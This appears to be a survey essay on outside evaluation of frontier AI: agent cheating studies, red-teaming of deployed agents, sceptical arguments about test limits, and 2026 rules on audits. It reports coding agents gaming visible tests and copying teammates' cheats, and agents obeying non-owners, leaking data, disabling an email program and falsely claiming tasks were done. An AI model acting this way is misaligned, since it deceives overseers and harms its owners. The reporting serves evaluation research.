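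Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The first cheat often appeared without the experimenter's help. In teams that started with an empty file, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without it, agents in teams with an empty file cheated in only 4 of 68. An evaluator who leaves out one harmless-looking sentence could therefore miss most of the cheating that occurs when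 a customer later includes it.

Testing agents one at a time can badly understate the risk from a team. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating alone, the chance that at least one in a team of 16 will cheat is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents read it, nearly all of them will probably copy it. Averaged across all teams, including those in which no agent cheats at first, about two-thirds of agents would cheat in the next round.

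Vaid also tried several ways of stopping the spread. These results come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
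| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on review. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, but that the code also shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might help, but Vaid did not test this.

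Cheating could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, no agent cheated, so an evaluator who chose that problem would have found no cheating.

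The study is large, but its total of 20,111 agents makes it look slightly broader than it is, because Vaid counted each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds, and about 80% of the total used Luna. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different set-up, found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

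Since no agent could pass Vaid's tests honestly, the rates on ordinary work are probably much lower. But real agents sometimes get impossible tasks and a way to share their work, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators can run agents in the kind of team a customer will use, plant a cheat and measure how far it spreads. For companies that run such teams, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

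### Real users and harms nobody thought of

Coding tests rarely include a second person who wants something the agent's owner would refuse. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested agents in that situation by having twenty researchers try for two weeks to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and a command line, with no restrictions on which tools they could use.

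The researchers describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and fell for impersonation. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that someone wanted kept confidential, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

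The eleven examples show that these weaknesses exist, but not how common such failures are. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and they resisted some attacks, such as a request to help fake the sender of an email. None of the failures was close to catastrophic. But an agent that cannot reliably tell who is entitled to give it orders would be much more dangerous inside a power company, and a high score on a programming test does not show that an agent can do this.

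Testing an agent with the permissions and users it will have in deployment would narrow this gap, as would starting with few permissions and adding more as evidence accumulates. Open-ended attacks can also uncover some problems missing from the evaluator's list, but not all of them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from very different material than people do, so a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that no expert had considered. An evaluator would have no reason to test for such threats.

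### The sceptical case

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that some of these problems will remain however hard evaluators work. They accept that when a model succeeds at a task, this proves it has the ability. They also think that evaluators could, in principle, judge whether people can misuse an existing model, if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding its dangerous uses. They doubt that evaluators meet this condition today. It becomes much harder to meet if the model's weights leak, because attackers can then do almost anything to the model that an evaluator can.

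A central argument against relying on a passed evaluation is that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out all its abilities. An evaluator concerned with misuse can ignore abilities that no human could draw out, but a misaligned model acting on its own might use them. Fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill if people can provide examples of it, but they cannot provide examples of a kind of attack they have never thought of. Good behaviour in a honeypot also does not prove that a model has good aims, since the model may have recognised the test.

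They are equally doubtful about forecasting. A milder "precursor" ability may not give developers the warning they often count on, because the dangerous ability may follow before the next test, or a single breakthrough may produce both at once. AISI had no such warning on its Zero Energy range, where OpenAI's models went straight from total failure to complete success.

The claim about upper limits seems too strong for weak models, which may fail even at much easier versions of a dangerous task. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score was different because it showed that the model could already exploit some of the flaws, so treating the score as an upper limit would have been a mistake. The claim becomes more convincing as models improve and fail fewer of the easier tasks, as METR's trouble with Claude Mythos 5 suggests.

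The Frontier Risk Report partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection, because METR did state a limit on what internal agents could do. METR said that the breadth of its analysis and its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Some of its evidence, such as information about how the models work and how companies monitor them, did not come from test scores. However, the conclusion also depended on agents being poor at stealth, which METR inferred partly from their failures. Barnett and Thiergart distrust that kind of inference, so the bound is still open to their objection, although it is better supported than one based on tests alone.

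Evaluations are still useful, as Barnett and Thiergart agree. A developer that sees its model break into a test network knows that its safeguards must handle at least that level of ability. Governments and companies can also use such results as concrete evidence in discussions, and agree on which results should trigger stronger precautions. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to commit to halting when a test result crosses a red line, and to set that line well below the dangerous level because tests tend to understate ability. In their view, an evaluation can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but waiting until then may be dangerous.

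Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For instance, a developer that relies on a failed hacking test would have to explain why it expects no better scaffold to appear before the next test. Development would stop if the developer could not justify its assumptions. This would make the uncertainty much easier to see, though it would not remove it. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that they have no adequate answer to what could ensure safety instead.

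### Assessing whole companies periodically

METR would rather assess whole companies periodically than single models at release, and thinks the entire industry should adopt this approach. A company-wide assessment can cover models the company never releases, agents working together on its systems, and the monitoring meant to catch them. It also continues after a launch, when a pre-release test is out of date. METR lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, the same period as its detailed work at Anthropic.

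A regular schedule can still be too slow. In the five months between the two exercises, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. METR judged the catastrophic risk from them to be low, but if it had been high, the verdict would have come far too late.

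The right interval between assessments also depends on how fast the company is developing its systems. If Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported, six months now allows roughly as much progress as a year did before. It would make sense to assess sooner after a serious incident or an unexpectedly large jump in ability, and to give evaluators some access between assessments so that they notice when one is due.

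People also disagree about what outside investigators should produce. Much of the discussion in 2026 was about verifying companies' safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator had been careless or too friendly to the company.

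Cotra accepts that investigators cannot publish everything. She and her colleagues described their methods in the Hugging Face investigation but did not share the prompts they used to analyse the transcripts. The November assessment of Anthropic had many redactions and fell much further short of her standard. Assessing a whole company covers much of what testing one model misses, but it relies on the kind of information that companies are least willing to publish.

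## What developers and governments do with the results

Outside evaluators report what they find, but the developer usually decides what happens next. It may release the model as planned, delay the release, limit who can use the model, add safeguards before releasing it, or do nothing that outsiders can see.

Customers notice at once if they cannot use a model, but a delay is very hard to detect because developers rarely announce release dates far enough ahead for anyone to notice a change. Sometimes a developer responds by changing its argument about risk rather than the model, as when Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report after METR criticised it.

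A developer's safety policy should show in advance which results would lead to which actions. Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments are usually too vague for that. It is also often hard to check afterwards whether a company has kept them.

### How often companies visibly respond

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors for Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published policies.

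The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%).

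Governments also did little with the results. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy in some documented way, but only one had led to binding action.

The 86% figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored, because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, since describing how they blocked an attack may help the next attacker. The figure also combines findings from invited evaluators with findings from academics who may have had no contact with the developer, and the response rate could differ a lot between the two groups. If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may never appear in a published report.

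It is worrying when developers do not disclose fixes, because outsiders cannot tell whether they made any, and nobody can retest a fix without knowing that it exists. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended adopting those bodies' formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

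### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. On 2 June it said it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic chose that restriction, and AISI had no power to impose or lift it. AISI contributed independent evidence, from its simulated networks, that caution made sense. Without that evidence, outsiders would have had more reason to wonder whether calling the model "too dangerous to release" was partly marketing.

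The restriction has not been shown to result from outside testing. Anthropic had its own results, and it may have had other reasons for a decision that agrees with an evaluator's findings. Under the Belfer Center's definition, the restriction would count as a response only if Anthropic had explicitly attributed it to an outside finding.

AISI found a newer checkpoint of the model more capable than the first, so capability tests did not support the decision to give 150 more organisations access. The case for wider access had to depend on who the new users were, what good they could do with the model, and how well Anthropic could detect misuse. An evaluator could examine those things too, but would have to inspect safeguards and customer checks.

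### The rules in December 2026

Few rules require anyone outside the company to test a model before release. The table includes Illinois because it is the first US state to require independent audits.

| Rule | Who must test or audit | Must they be independent? | When | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators of models with systemic risk, if the developer has signed the code | Yes, with two exemptions | Before release | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
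| California's SB 53 | Large developers assess their own models | No | By the time of release | A summary of the assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | No | The same, from 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | An auditor hired by each large developer | Yes | Every year from 2028 | A redacted audit report with a summary |
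| US voluntary testing framework | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The government does the testing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No results; the process is classified |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by each of six companies | Yes, but without a definition | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | No commitment to publish |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the code adds a requirement to use outside evaluators. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories are exempt from this added requirement if they have already shown that the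 model is comparably safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. As long as evaluators are scarce, the second exemption could excuse many developers.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These are the strongest powers of any jurisdiction in the table, but the unit responsible for evaluation had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

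California relies on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it can comply by reporting that none were. The law also covers catastrophic risk from internal use, which testing at release can miss. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

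SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, for example by evading its developer's control. This threshold is far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that trained more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model that it doesn't cover.

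New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version does not require an outside audit, though some early summaries mention one. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

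Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting a law that requires AI developers to arrange audits. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The penalty for failing to arrange an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is little for companies of this size.

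The Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, and may do so without ever testing the model on a task. If the framework commits the company to very little, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that California's law would let a company announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

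### What Washington has asked for

US federal testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to certain models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and ruled out compulsory licensing (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The White House completed the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework covers hacking ability, so a model could do well on these tests and still be dangerous in other ways.

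The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Secrecy is reasonable for test tasks that would help an attacker, but harder to justify for the number of models tested or the kinds of action that followed.

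Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

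The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

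The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the September text, they would assess whether the company's controls work. In the December statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do the first job largely from records and interviews, but the second seems to require repeated access to new models. Each company may choose the easier reading, and a signed contract on 31 December will not show which it chose.

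In June, two House members released a draft bill that would require third-party audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. EY thought at the time that Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

When an evaluator needs the developer's consent, the developer can withdraw it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

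Industry groups prefer to let developers choose whether to have their systems assessed by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". This wording lets a developer avoid an inconvenient assessment by judging it inappropriate, though there are also serious objections to making outside tests compulsory.

Cost is probably the weakest of these objections for the largest companies. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Expert staff cost much more than computing, and a demanding evaluation also takes up the time of the developer's own engineers just before a launch, so smaller companies would need lighter rules.

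Delay matters more when developers are racing each other. At the growth rate METR estimated in January, time horizons rise by about 17% in 30 days and 61% in 90, so a developer that waits three months may release a model that is already well behind. This is partly a reason to require the wait by law, because under a voluntary system only the most careful developer loses ground. If the law makes every developer wait, they lose ground only to companies beyond its reach.

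A shortage of expertise limits auditing. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its annual audit requirement until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. A legal deadline would attract people and money to the work, but it could also attract firms that can audit paperwork and would not notice an agent cheating on a test.

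A law that made release depend on passing outside tests might also lock in poor methods, since AISI itself thought such tests could not certify a system as safe. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded by requiring evidence without prescribing a result. Its approach is a good answer to those who oppose all compulsory testing on scientific grounds, but it does not justify a licence based on today's tests.

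False assurance is the hardest objection to answer, because compulsory testing could increase it. Customers may take a legally required audit to mean that the government considers the model safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement with required sections on what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. These statements would help careful readers, but others will remember only that the company passed.

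On balance, the case for requiring developers to give evaluators access, publish the evaluators' findings and respond to them seems stronger than the case for a compulsory safety certificate. A duty to respond does not depend on perfect tests, because a developer that thought a finding was wrong could explain why, and readers could judge the explanation. In the Belfer Center's study, such a duty would have produced an answer to each of the 154 findings that had no documented response, even if many of those answers only stated disagreement.

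### Who could certify the evaluators

Requirements for who may do this work also vary. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The White House Accord is vaguer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

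Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but her main example is persuasive: a firm that helped design a company's safety controls should not judge them. She also argues that assessments need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. The American accounting body AICPA and the certifier AIUC have begun to combine the two by offering an established kind of security examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

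Governments could choose the assessors instead. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies. That would make them less convincing judges of a model the government was eager to use.

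*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a separate oversight body that would designate evaluators and receive their full reports, including confidential material. The body could also compare evaluators across many assessments and notice if one rarely found a problem.

A qualified, independent evaluator may still be unable to find a dangerous ability. A certifier could test this directly, as an inspector might send a laboratory a sample whose contents the inspector already knows. The certifier could give each applicant a password-locked model and a set of test runs containing some carefully disguised cheating, and approve only those that found both the hidden skill and the cheating.
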